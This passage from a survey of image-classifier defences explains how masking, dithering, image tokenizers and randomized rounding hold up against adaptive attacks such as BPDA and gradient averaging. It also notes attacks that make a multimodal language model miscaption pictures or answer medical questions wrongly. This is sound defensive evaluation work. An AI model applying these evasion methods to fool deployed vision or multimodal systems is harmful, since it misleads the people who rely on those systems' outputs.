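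An attacker can target only the classifier by changing the object's pixels and leaving the mask unchanged. This alone defeated the naturally trained MS-COCO network, even with outlines drawn by people.

An attacker who aims at the mask tries to make M cut away part of the object or let some background through. Many such programs score each pixel and keep those above a cutoff, which gives them the same weak point as rounding. Suppose a pixel with brightness 0.6 has a score of 0.51 and the cutoff is 0.5. If the attacker can lower the score to 0.49, the pixel turns black and the classifier's input changes by 0.6, about 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attacker can also use the background again, because a pixel's score usually depends on its surroundings. An attacker can pursue both aims at once by following gradients through M and f together, using BPDA to get past the cutoff.

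### Random masks in ME-Net

A defender can choose the mask at random so that the attacker can't target it. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set random pixels to black and then rebuilt the picture from the rest. They reasoned that an attacker's changes have a fine, local structure that random gaps would break up, while the object's large-scale pattern would survive.

The rebuilding step treats the picture as a matrix, a table of numbers, with the red, green and blue tables joined into one. Any matrix is a sum of simple layers, each made from one column pattern and one row pattern, and a layer's singular value measures its strength. In most CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five layers capture 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared values). A picture with so few strong layers is highly repetitive, so the remaining pixels largely determine the missing ones. ME-Net's main method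 searches for the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values that roughly matches the remaining pixels. A faster method, singular-value thresholding, discards the weak layers.

For training, Yang and colleagues made ten masked and rebuilt copies of each picture, keeping a different share of the pixels in each. At test time, the system draws one new random mask. The method raised accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 93.4% to 94.9%, probably because the copies serve as additional training data.

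The claimed robustness was also high. Yang and colleagues reported 40.8% accuracy with natural training against a 1,000-step BPDA attack at 8/255, whereas other preprocessing defences had fallen to 9% or less. Adding adversarial training raised the reported accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. With a wider network, these last two figures were 55.1% and 46.8%.

They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One attacked a rebuilt version of the picture, and the other restricted the changes to the picture's strongest layers. Against the naturally trained network, the first left 41.5% accuracy and the second 64.9%. Both were weaker than plain BPDA, which is a warning sign like the one with thermometer encoding, so we can learn little from these results about how robust ME-Net is.

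### Averaging over the random masks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined ME-Net and twelve other published defences. Nearly all had already been tested against some adaptive attack, but stronger attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

The original attack on ME-Net did not properly account for the randomness. It computed each step's gradient for one random mask, but the classifier would draw a different mask when classifying the final image. Much of each step therefore exploited a mask that would never recur. Restarting the attack many times doesn't help if every attempt follows equally noisy gradients.

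The remedy is to average the gradient over many masks before taking each step:

average gradient = (1/n) · [ ∇L(r₁) + ∇L(r₂) + … + ∇L(rₙ) ]

where L(rᵢ) is the loss with random mask rᵢ. The average points towards changes that harm the classifier under most masks. Tramèr and colleagues used n = 40, which reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about six (√40), and kept BPDA for the rebuilding step. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255.

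| Rebuilding method and training | Original claim | Original attack repeated | Gradients averaged over 40 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of singular values, natural | 40.8% | – | 13% |
| Singular-value thresholding, natural | – | 35% | 15% |
| Singular-value thresholding, adversarial | 51.9% | 50% | 32% |
| Smallest sum of singular values, adversarial | 52.8% | – | not tested |

They skipped the last row because training that network would have taken about ten years of processor time.

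Adversarially trained networks with ME-Net were less robust than the same kind of network adversarially trained without ME-Net, which keeps over 40% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst changes. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way.

Little of the remaining 15% comes from masking at test time. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and rebuilding steps and attacked the naturally trained network directly, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary naturally trained network falls to about zero. Training on damaged pictures had evidently made the network slightly more robust, as Yang and colleagues had hoped. But singular-value thresholding, which was meant to rebuild the pictures, produced output almost identical to the masked input, and the network sometimes misclassified an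 unattacked picture because of an unlucky mask.

### Foreground maps used only in training

If the mask appears only in training, the attacker has no mask to manipulate at test time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024, published at ICCV 2025). They built on a form of adversarial training that also uses inverse adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly to make the network more confident in the right answer. Training pulls the network's output on an attacked picture towards its output on the inverse one. They found that the network's confidence on inverse examples often came from the background, as if it recognised a sheep by the grass.

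Their method, DHAT, corrects the target in several steps:

1. Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which regions of a picture contributed most to a network's decision, produces a map of the unaltered training picture. Regions below a cutoff count as background.
2. The network being trained scores the whole inverse example, giving a list of class scores z, and then scores its background alone, giving z_B.
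3. The corrected target is z − z_B. If the whole picture scores 9 for "sheep" and the grass alone scores 4, the target is 5.
4. Training pulls the scores for the attacked picture towards this target. A second term rewards the part of z that is at right angles to z_B, which the background's scores can't account for.

"Foreground" here means whatever was useful to an existing network, which may differ from the object's true outline. The trained model is an ordinary classifier with no masking step, so standard attacks suit it well. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack, and PGD with up to 50 steps.

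Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, extended DHAT because they thought it removed too much. They took 50 pictures from each ImageNet class and used outlines from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to delete the backgrounds. Many classes lost accuracy, while others lost little or gained. Their version, HICAT, therefore subtracts only w · z_B, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that a small network estimates for each picture. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same network design.

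| Adversarial training with inverse examples | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No foreground terms | 82.94% | 52.17% |
| DHAT, Grad-CAM maps | 83.95% | 53.10% |
| DHAT, SAM outlines | 85.65% | 56.38% |
| HICAT, Grad-CAM maps | 85.92% | 54.56% |

Almost all of this robustness comes from adversarial training. In a separate test of DHAT's two foreground terms, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.35% with neither term and 50.25% with both. Better outlines helped more than the adjustable weight, although SAM also adds knowledge from its own large training set. Synthetic training images helped even more. With 200,000 of them, HICAT reached 61.32%, well below the roughly 75% of the best adversarially trained models.

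Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that DHAT narrows the gap in accuracy between training and test pictures. Under AutoAttack, the gap shrank from 9.38 points to 3.51, but mostly because training accuracy fell from 61.45% to 56.61%. Test accuracy rose by only one point.

There is also reason to doubt the explanation for HICAT's gain. Luo and colleagues judge a background by d, the confidence that a fixed network loses when noise replaces the object. Their formula for the background's usefulness reduces to

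d / ( |d| + ξ )

where ξ is a small constant. The result is close to +1 whenever the object adds noticeable confidence, whether the background helps or is merely irrelevant. In both cases w is near zero, and the method subtracts almost nothing. The small network that estimates the score may smooth it out, but the score itself hardly separates helpful backgrounds from useless ones.

### Object outlines as extra training pictures

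In *Increasing Adversarial Robustness Around Uncertain Boundary Regions with Amodal Segmentation*, Alemany, Pissinou and Yang (2024) also used masks only in training, but added them as separate pictures. An amodal mask shows an object's full shape, including parts hidden behind something else. They added just over 20,000 masks from the segmentation program Mask R-CNN to 92,544 MS-COCO pictures in four broad classes (animal, food, vehicle and person). Mask R-CNN normally outlines only the visible part of an object, so it is unclear how many of the masks included hidden parts.

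They attacked 500 correctly classified pictures with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, at budgets of up to 0.8. Averaged over those budgets, the masks raised accuracy by 7.28 points under FGSM and 6.65 under PGD. Under PGD, masks alone raised accuracy by 3.6 points more than adversarial training alone, which raised it by roughly three. Combining the two raised accuracy by about ten points over no defence.

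These comparisons are weak evidence that masks can replace adversarial training. The average includes budgets above 0.5, which no classifier can withstand. Alemany and colleagues also left every attack setting except the budget at the software's default. In a related test, they searched for the smallest one-step change that would fool each network. The search failed on 36.2% of pictures even for the undefended network, which suggests that the attack was missing many adversarial examples. Adversarial training usually gains far more than three points under PGD, so its training settings or the range of budgets probably put it at a disadvantage.

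### Covering a patch completely

Masking works much better against a patch attack, in which the attacker can set the pixels in one small region to any values but can't change the rest. A printed sticker on a road sign is an example. Rounding doesn't help, because the attacker can print the patch in pure black and white.

Covering the patch removes the whole attack, because it leaves exactly the original picture with a black square on it, whatever the patch contained. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) bases a certificate on this. It tries a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is, so the defence never has to find the patch.

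*PatchCURE* (2023) states that if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks along one side of the picture start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. A patch covering about 2% of a 224-by-224 picture is 32 pixels wide. With s = 33, the masks must be 64 pixels wide, and six positions in each direction are enough. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

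One of the 36 masked copies is therefore free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which. Xiang and colleagues identify the right answer with a second round of masking:

1. The classifier labels all 36 masked copies. If the labels agree, the system returns that label.
2. If they disagree, the system takes each copy with a minority label and applies every mask to it again.
3. If all these doubly masked copies keep the minority label, the system returns it. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

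If the classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks, the system always returns the correct answer. The copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the right label, even if the attacker controls the other copies. If that label is in the minority, it passes the second round, because a second mask only hides more of a clean picture. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label.

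The certificate requires only 666 predictions, one for each pair of masks, counting a mask paired with itself. These cover every patch of that size, because a picture with the patch masked out is the same whatever the attacker drew. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% accuracy on unattacked pictures and certified 62.1% of test pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Earlier certified defences had reached only about 55% accuracy on unattacked pictures.

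Later work has raised these figures. *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% natural and 75.5% robust accuracy with a vision transformer and a 2% patch, compared with 82.4% and 64.9% for the strongest earlier transformer defence it compares against. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one picture several labels. PatchCleanser's certificate requires the correct label and an unaltered picture, so it measures performance on a test set but can't certify a new picture in use. *MRCert* (2026) presents a method for certifying pictures that may already contain a patch.

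### Small changes to every pixel

The argument for patches fails under an L∞ limit because the attack can alter the whole picture. The spacing rule requires a mask at least 224 pixels wide to cover a 224-pixel-wide attack, which leaves nothing to classify. Each 64-pixel mask in the example above would leave 92% of the altered pixels in place. No masked copy would match a masked copy of the original, so correct answers on clean pictures would no longer guarantee correct answers on attacked ones.

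Larger masks remove more of the changes, but they soon reduce accuracy. In *CertMask*'s tests with convolutional networks, robust accuracy against a 2% patch fell from 68.5% to 54.3% as the mask width grew from 56 to 120 pixels, because larger masks hide more of the object. Even a 120-pixel mask covers only 29% of a 224-by-224 picture.

The certificate depends on where the altered pixels are as well as how many there are, because a single mask must hide them all while leaving enough of the object to recognise. A 32-by-32 patch contains 1,024 pixels. If an attacker could scatter that many changes across the picture, no mask in the set would cover them all.

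## Quantised inputs in recent vision models

Rounding is more attractive to defenders now than in 2018, because many systems share one large pretrained network among several tasks. An attack that fools the shared network can damage every task at once, and adversarially retraining such a network takes a lot of compute. Two newer forms of discretisation differ enough from plain rounding that the old result might not apply to them. Dithering rounds the pixels but spreads the rounding errors over their neighbours. Image tokenizers round the output of a learned encoder instead of the pixels.

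### Dithering a row of pixels

Dithering is an old printing technique that imitates shades of grey with black and white dots. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through the picture row by row, rounding each pixel to the nearest allowed level and adding the rounding error to neighbours it hasn't reached yet. The pixel on the right gets 7/16 of the error, and three pixels in the row below share the rest. The table shows a simplified version with one row of five pixels and two levels, where the whole error goes to the pixel on the right.

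| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Value plus carried error | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error passed on | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

Plain rounding would turn all five pixels black. Dithering turns two of them white, so the average brightness stays at 0.40.

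If an attacker lowers every pixel by 0.03, plain rounding still gives five black pixels, but the dithered row changes from 0 1 0 1 0 to 0 1 0 0 1. The carried error can bring a pixel of any value close to the cutoff, so dithering removes the protection that separability provides. It also preserves the attacker's change to the average brightness. If an attacker raised the black background of a digit to 0.3, rounding would restore it to black, but dithering would turn about 30% of it white.

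Dithering can therefore help only by breaking up the fine pattern of the attacker's changes. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (Lo and Patel, 2021) proposed two-level dithering for CIFAR-10 for this reason. It also argued that the gradients would be hard to approximate with BPDA. That would make adversarial examples harder to find, but it wouldn't remove them.

### Three levels, twenty levels and a blur

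Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, extended the idea to colour pictures with 2 to 20 levels per channel. Their main network was the smallest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They left it unchanged and tested it on classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), depth estimation and image retrieval. They also tested PaliGemma, which combines an image encoder with a language model, on captioning and answering questions about pictures.

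Each attack took 50 steps with a budget of 3/255. The attacks were PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, and the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which randomly resizes, flips, rotates or otherwise alters blocks of the picture and averages the gradients over many altered copies. This makes its changes more likely to survive preprocessing. In the main tests, none of the attacks took the dithering into account. The table gives classification accuracy on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The last two columns add a Gaussian blur after the dithering.

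| Levels per channel | Natural | PGD | SIA | Natural, with blur | SIA, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dithering | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 90.83% | 69.72% |
| 2 | 27.52% | 29.23% | 27.79% | 89.25% | 80.21% |
| 3 | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% | 90.83% | 79.55% |
| 4 | 93.32% | 84.80% | 55.44% | 90.83% | 77.72% |
| 8 | 93.71% | 56.49% | 6.42% | 90.83% | 72.08% |
| 20 | 94.89% | 7.86% | 0.66% | 90.83% | 70.38% |

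Belousov and colleagues favour three levels. With two, the network can hardly recognise unaltered pictures unless the rounded image is then blurred, and with 20, rounding barely weakens the attack. Spreading the rounding error helps, since without it three levels gave only 85.85% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 65.66% under SIA.

Most of the protection, however, comes from the blur. Blurring alone raised accuracy under SIA from 0.39% to 69.72%, and three-level dithering added ten points to that. Under PGD, blurring alone achieved 88.60%, and dithering added less than half a point. SIA lowered the accuracy of PaliGemma's answers to open-ended questions from 77.12% to 32.70%. Blurring the input raised it to 61.48%, and three-level dithering without a blur raised it to 62.15%.

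Larger encoders tolerated dithering better. The largest DINOv2 version tested, with 300 million parameters, had an average precision of 88.91% for image retrieval on unaltered pictures. Under the SIA attack, its average precision was 1.56% with no defence and 88.85% with three-level dithering and no blur.

### An adaptive attack that left out the blur

Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. The attack used the simplest form of BPDA. It rounded the picture either at every step or at random with a probability of one half, and with 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 levels. For each defence, they reported the lowest accuracy that any of these settings produced under SIA:

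| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Strongest adaptive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| 3 levels | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| 3 levels and blur | 79.55% | 77.33% |
| 4 levels | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| 4 levels and blur | 77.72% | 75.62% |

The paper presents the small drops in the rows with a blur as evidence that the defence is robust. But the attack it describes rounds the picture without blurring it, so it leaves out the step that contributes most. Blurring is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so its gradient can be computed exactly. An attacker could treat the blur as one more layer of the network and run ordinary PGD through both. DINOv2 had no adversarial training, and naturally trained networks usually lose almost all their accuracy at budgets like this one. The 67.37% for blurring alone therefore probably reflects the attack's weakness. The blur erases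 fine-grained changes, though, so an attacker would need smoother ones, and the true figure might be above zero.

The attack was also unexpectedly weaker when it copied the defence. Against three levels with a blur, an attacker who always rounded to three levels, exactly as the defence does, left 89.91% accuracy, while one who knew nothing about the defence left 79.55%. When the attack rounded at every step, even the undefended network kept 91.61% accuracy in one setting. Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding constrains the gradients too much. Because such an attack can't fool an undefended network, it doesn't test whether the defence works.

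The results show that dithering disrupts attacks that don't account for it, but they give little idea of its robust accuracy against an informed attacker. Nobody appears to have published an independent test. The most useful tests would be PGD through both the dithering and the blur, with averaged gradients if necessary, and an attack that needs no gradients.

### Learned codebooks in image tokenizers

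A discrete image tokenizer turns a picture into a short sequence of codewords, much as a text tokenizer turns a sentence into word pieces. An encoder network first converts the picture x into T lists of numbers, called embeddings. The tokenizer then replaces each embedding h_i(x) with the nearest codeword e_k from a learned codebook:

q_i = the k that makes ‖h_i(x) − e_k‖₂ smallest

Depending on the tokenizer, each embedding corresponds to one patch of the picture or can draw on the whole picture. The model that follows the tokenizer receives only the codewords. TiTok, for example, represents a 256-by-256 picture as 128 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codewords.

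The budget limits how far each pixel value can move. Pixel rounding acts on those values directly, but a tokenizer rounds embeddings that an encoder computes from them. The encoder can turn a tiny change in the picture into a large change in the embeddings, so even widely spaced codewords may not protect them.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested this with an attack that needs no labels and ignores whatever model comes after the tokenizer. It looks for the change δ within the budget that makes

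‖h₁(x+δ) − h₁(x)‖² + … + ‖h_T(x+δ) − h_T(x)‖²

as large as possible, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They also ran supervised attacks on the whole system, including AutoAttack for classification, which they adapted to pass gradients through the codebook step.

At 2/255, the label-free attack changed nearly all of TiTok's tokens. In FuseLIP-B, a model that matches pictures to text, successful attacks changed an average of 122.8 of the 128 tokens, and unsuccessful ones 118.3. A changed token can evidently carry almost the same meaning as the original, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of damage.

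Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared four versions of the attack, which measured distance using the embeddings before or after the codebook step rounded them. Measuring before rounding worked best. All four versions used the same gradients, but APGD also uses the measured distance to choose its best candidate. The distance after rounding changes only when an embedding crosses a boundary, so it often doesn't reflect progress, which helps explain the result. At 4/255 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, FuseLIP-B kept 37.6% accuracy when the attack measured distance before rounding and 49.0% when it measured distance after rounding.

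The comparison covers only label-free attacks. AutoAttack reduced the same model to 0.0% at the same budget, so its robust accuracy is far below 37.6%. An attacker may still prefer a label-free attack, because the tokenizer is often public and much smaller than the language model that uses it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a label-free attack at 4/255 to make a language model caption a picture as if it showed a different scene.

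### Adversarial training of the tokenizer

To defend the tokenizers, Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained each encoder for one more pass through ImageNet. In each training step, they ran the label-free attack on a picture, then adjusted the encoder to keep the attacked picture's embeddings close to the original encoder's embeddings of the unaltered picture. They left the codebook and all later models unchanged.

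Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under supervised attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. UniTok is a second tokenizer, and it can classify pictures by comparing them with text. The last column gives averages over three question-answering datasets for a language model that receives UniTok's output.

| Tokenizer's training budget | FuseLIP-B, Imagenette | UniTok, ImageNet | UniTok with language model |
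|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 93.6% / 2.6% / 0.0% | 67.3% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 66.9% / 10.0% / 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 91.8% / 63.6% / 36.6% | 66.9% / 31.9% / 10.5% | 62.5% / 45.2% / 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 89.6% / 69.0% / 48.8% | 58.3% / 40.3% / 23.6% | 59.1% / 47.1% / 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 87.0% / 71.4% / 51.0% | 50.4% / 36.5% / 25.6% | 57.5% / 47.0% / 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 83.4% / 66.6% / 50.0% | 42.3% / 32.1% / 23.6% | 54.6% / 45.6% / 38.6% |

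The original tokenizers give almost no protection, even though they pass every picture through a codebook. Adversarial training makes them much more robust but lowers natural accuracy somewhat, and training with perturbations larger than 12/255 mostly makes both worse. As with CIFAR-10 photographs, the robustness comes from training the network rather than from rounding. It also carries over to the language model without retraining.

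Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report that the retrained tokenizers hardly changed any tokens under attack, with averages of 0.0 in nearly every test. They measured this with the same kind of label-free attack they had used in training, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. On ImageNet, UniTok trained at 8/255 had 61.5% accuracy under that attack at 4/255, no lower than its accuracy on unattacked images, but only 23.6% under AutoAttack. The model after the tokenizer sees only tokens, so AutoAttack must have changed some of them.

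Their comparison with supervised adversarial training of a whole classifier is also hard to interpret. The supervised version reached 79.4% on Imagenette at 2/255, but its tokenizer did badly on retrieval tasks it hadn't been trained for, with a natural accuracy of 15.2% on one task, compared with 71.8% for the original tokenizer. The label-free figures in the same comparison match the detailed results for two different sizes of FuseLIP, with the two retrieval tasks swapped. This undermines the paper's suggestion that a larger training set improved robustness. For FuseLIP-B trained at 8/255, accuracy on Imagenette at 2/255 was 67.0% with the larger set and 69.0% with ImageNet.

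### Changed tokens and displaced embeddings in medical images

A different group, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), has since extended the tokenizer attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. They compared two label-free attacks that push embeddings across the boundaries between codewords. One stops pushing an embedding once its token has changed, and the other keeps pushing. They also ran a supervised attack on a classifier that receives the picture rebuilt from the tokens.

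The table gives results for MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, at a budget equal to 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. AUC measures how well a classifier separates healthy from diseased cases, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

| Attack | Tokens changed | AUC from tokens | AUC from rebuilt picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.919 | 0.954 |
| Stops once the token changes | 99.3% | 0.868 | 0.951 |
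| Keeps pushing | 98.6% | 0.239 | 0.923 |
| Supervised, aimed at the rebuilt picture | 81.3% | 0.744 | 0.000 |

The first two attacks changed almost the same share of tokens, but the one that kept pushing moved the embeddings about twice as far and did far more damage. This supports Bhagwatkar and colleagues' decision to attack embeddings instead of token numbers. At four times the budget, both attacks changed about 100% of the tokens in a medical question-answering model built on MedITok, but the attack that stops left 98% of answers correct and the one that keeps pushing left 1%.

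Of the four tokenizers that Loughzali and colleagues tested, the closest to pixel rounding has no learned codebook and rounds each number in the embedding to fixed levels. The supervised attack reduced its AUC on rebuilt pictures from 0.847 to 0.000. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer's robustness depends on how later models use its output. However, the 0.744 for the classifier that reads the tokens should not count as robustness, because the supervised attack never targeted that classifier.

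None of the six defences they tried repaired every failure, and several failed once the attack was adapted to them. One of the six was the encoder training described above, with a different training objective. This only partly checks the method, because they did not retest the tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained, and no other group appears to have done so.

### Adding noise before rounding

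An older method, proposed in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019), adds random noise to each pixel to soften the jumps that make rounding vulnerable. It then replaces the pixel with the nearest of a few codewords, usually chosen from the picture itself. Suppose the codewords are black and white, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker raises a pixel from 0.48 to 0.51. The pixel would flip from black to white without noise, but with noise its chance of becoming white rises only from 42% to 54%.

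Zhang and Liang derived a certificate from this. They measured how much an attack can change the distribution of rounded pictures, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The classifier's margin is its probability of giving the right answer minus that of the likeliest wrong one. They showed that

margin after the attack ≥ margin before the attack − √(2 · KL)

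so a majority vote over enough noisy copies is still very likely to be right if KL is less than half the squared margin. (Their formal statement of the condition has the inequality reversed.)

The margin is at most 1, so KL must stay below 0.5. With noise alone, the bound on KL for a picture of d numbers is dε²/(2σ²), where σ is the noise level. For an MNIST digit at ε = 0.1, σ would have to exceed 2.8, almost three times the brightness range. Rounding makes the bound useful by removing nearly all the contribution from pixels close to a codeword. Pixels between codewords still add a lot to the bound. With σ = 0.1, two pixels at exactly 0.5 are enough to push it past 0.5. The certificate therefore depends on clustered pixel values, as plain rounding does.

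In their tests, the defence raised an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 12.0% to 94.4% at ε = 0.1. On a set of ImageNet pictures, they reported three to five times the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under PGD. Their attack averaged gradients over the noise, but it looked for changes that would fool a smooth version of the defence and then tried them on the real one. Athalye and colleagues had found this approach many times less effective against thermometer encoding than keeping the real defence on the forward pass. The ImageNet figures may therefore be much too high.

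No later re-evaluation of this defence seems to exist. The nearest test is in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), which attacked a close relative, randomised bit-depth reduction, on 100 ImageNet pictures by combining BPDA with gradient averaging. The attack still succeeded, but high-confidence adversarial examples needed a normalised L2 change of more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the defence's settings, compared with less than 0.02 for defences without randomness.

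### Rounding skeletons and binary data

Some programs that recognise human actions from the positions of a person's joints also use rounding. In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) rounded each joint coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and replaced some of the network's internal features with learned codewords. They attacked the system with BPDA, using PGD, APGD and SMART, an attack designed for skeleton data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on sequences that one of their networks had classified correctly.

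| What the system rounds | PGD, budget 0.01 | SMART | APGD, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.98% | 100% | 99.42% |
| Joint coordinates | 84.46% | 100% | 59.93% |
| Internal features | 5.94% | 3.28% | 100% |
| Both | 5.99% | 4.13% | 54.86% |

Rounding the coordinates alone leaves the network open to most attacks, as expected for values that don't cluster. If the values are evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push 20% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those then changes by 0.1.

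Chen, He and colleagues argue that the combined system absorbs small changes and doesn't merely hide gradients, but their own figures count against this. Every change that APGD made within 0.005 was also available to PGD at 0.01, so at least 54.86% of the sequences were vulnerable at the larger budget, but PGD found adversarial examples for only 5.99%. No independent evaluation of the system appears to be available.

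Rounding works as intended when the data are already discrete. In *Quantum Parity Representations*, Kim, Knitter and colleagues (2026) rounded binary inputs before classifying them. Accuracy matched the natural accuracy exactly up to ε = 0.3 and dropped sharply at 0.5. The researchers tested only the fast gradient sign method, but a stronger attack would also fail below 0.5, because rounding restores every input exactly. They describe the protection as a property of how the system receives its data and do not claim that the classifier itself is robust.
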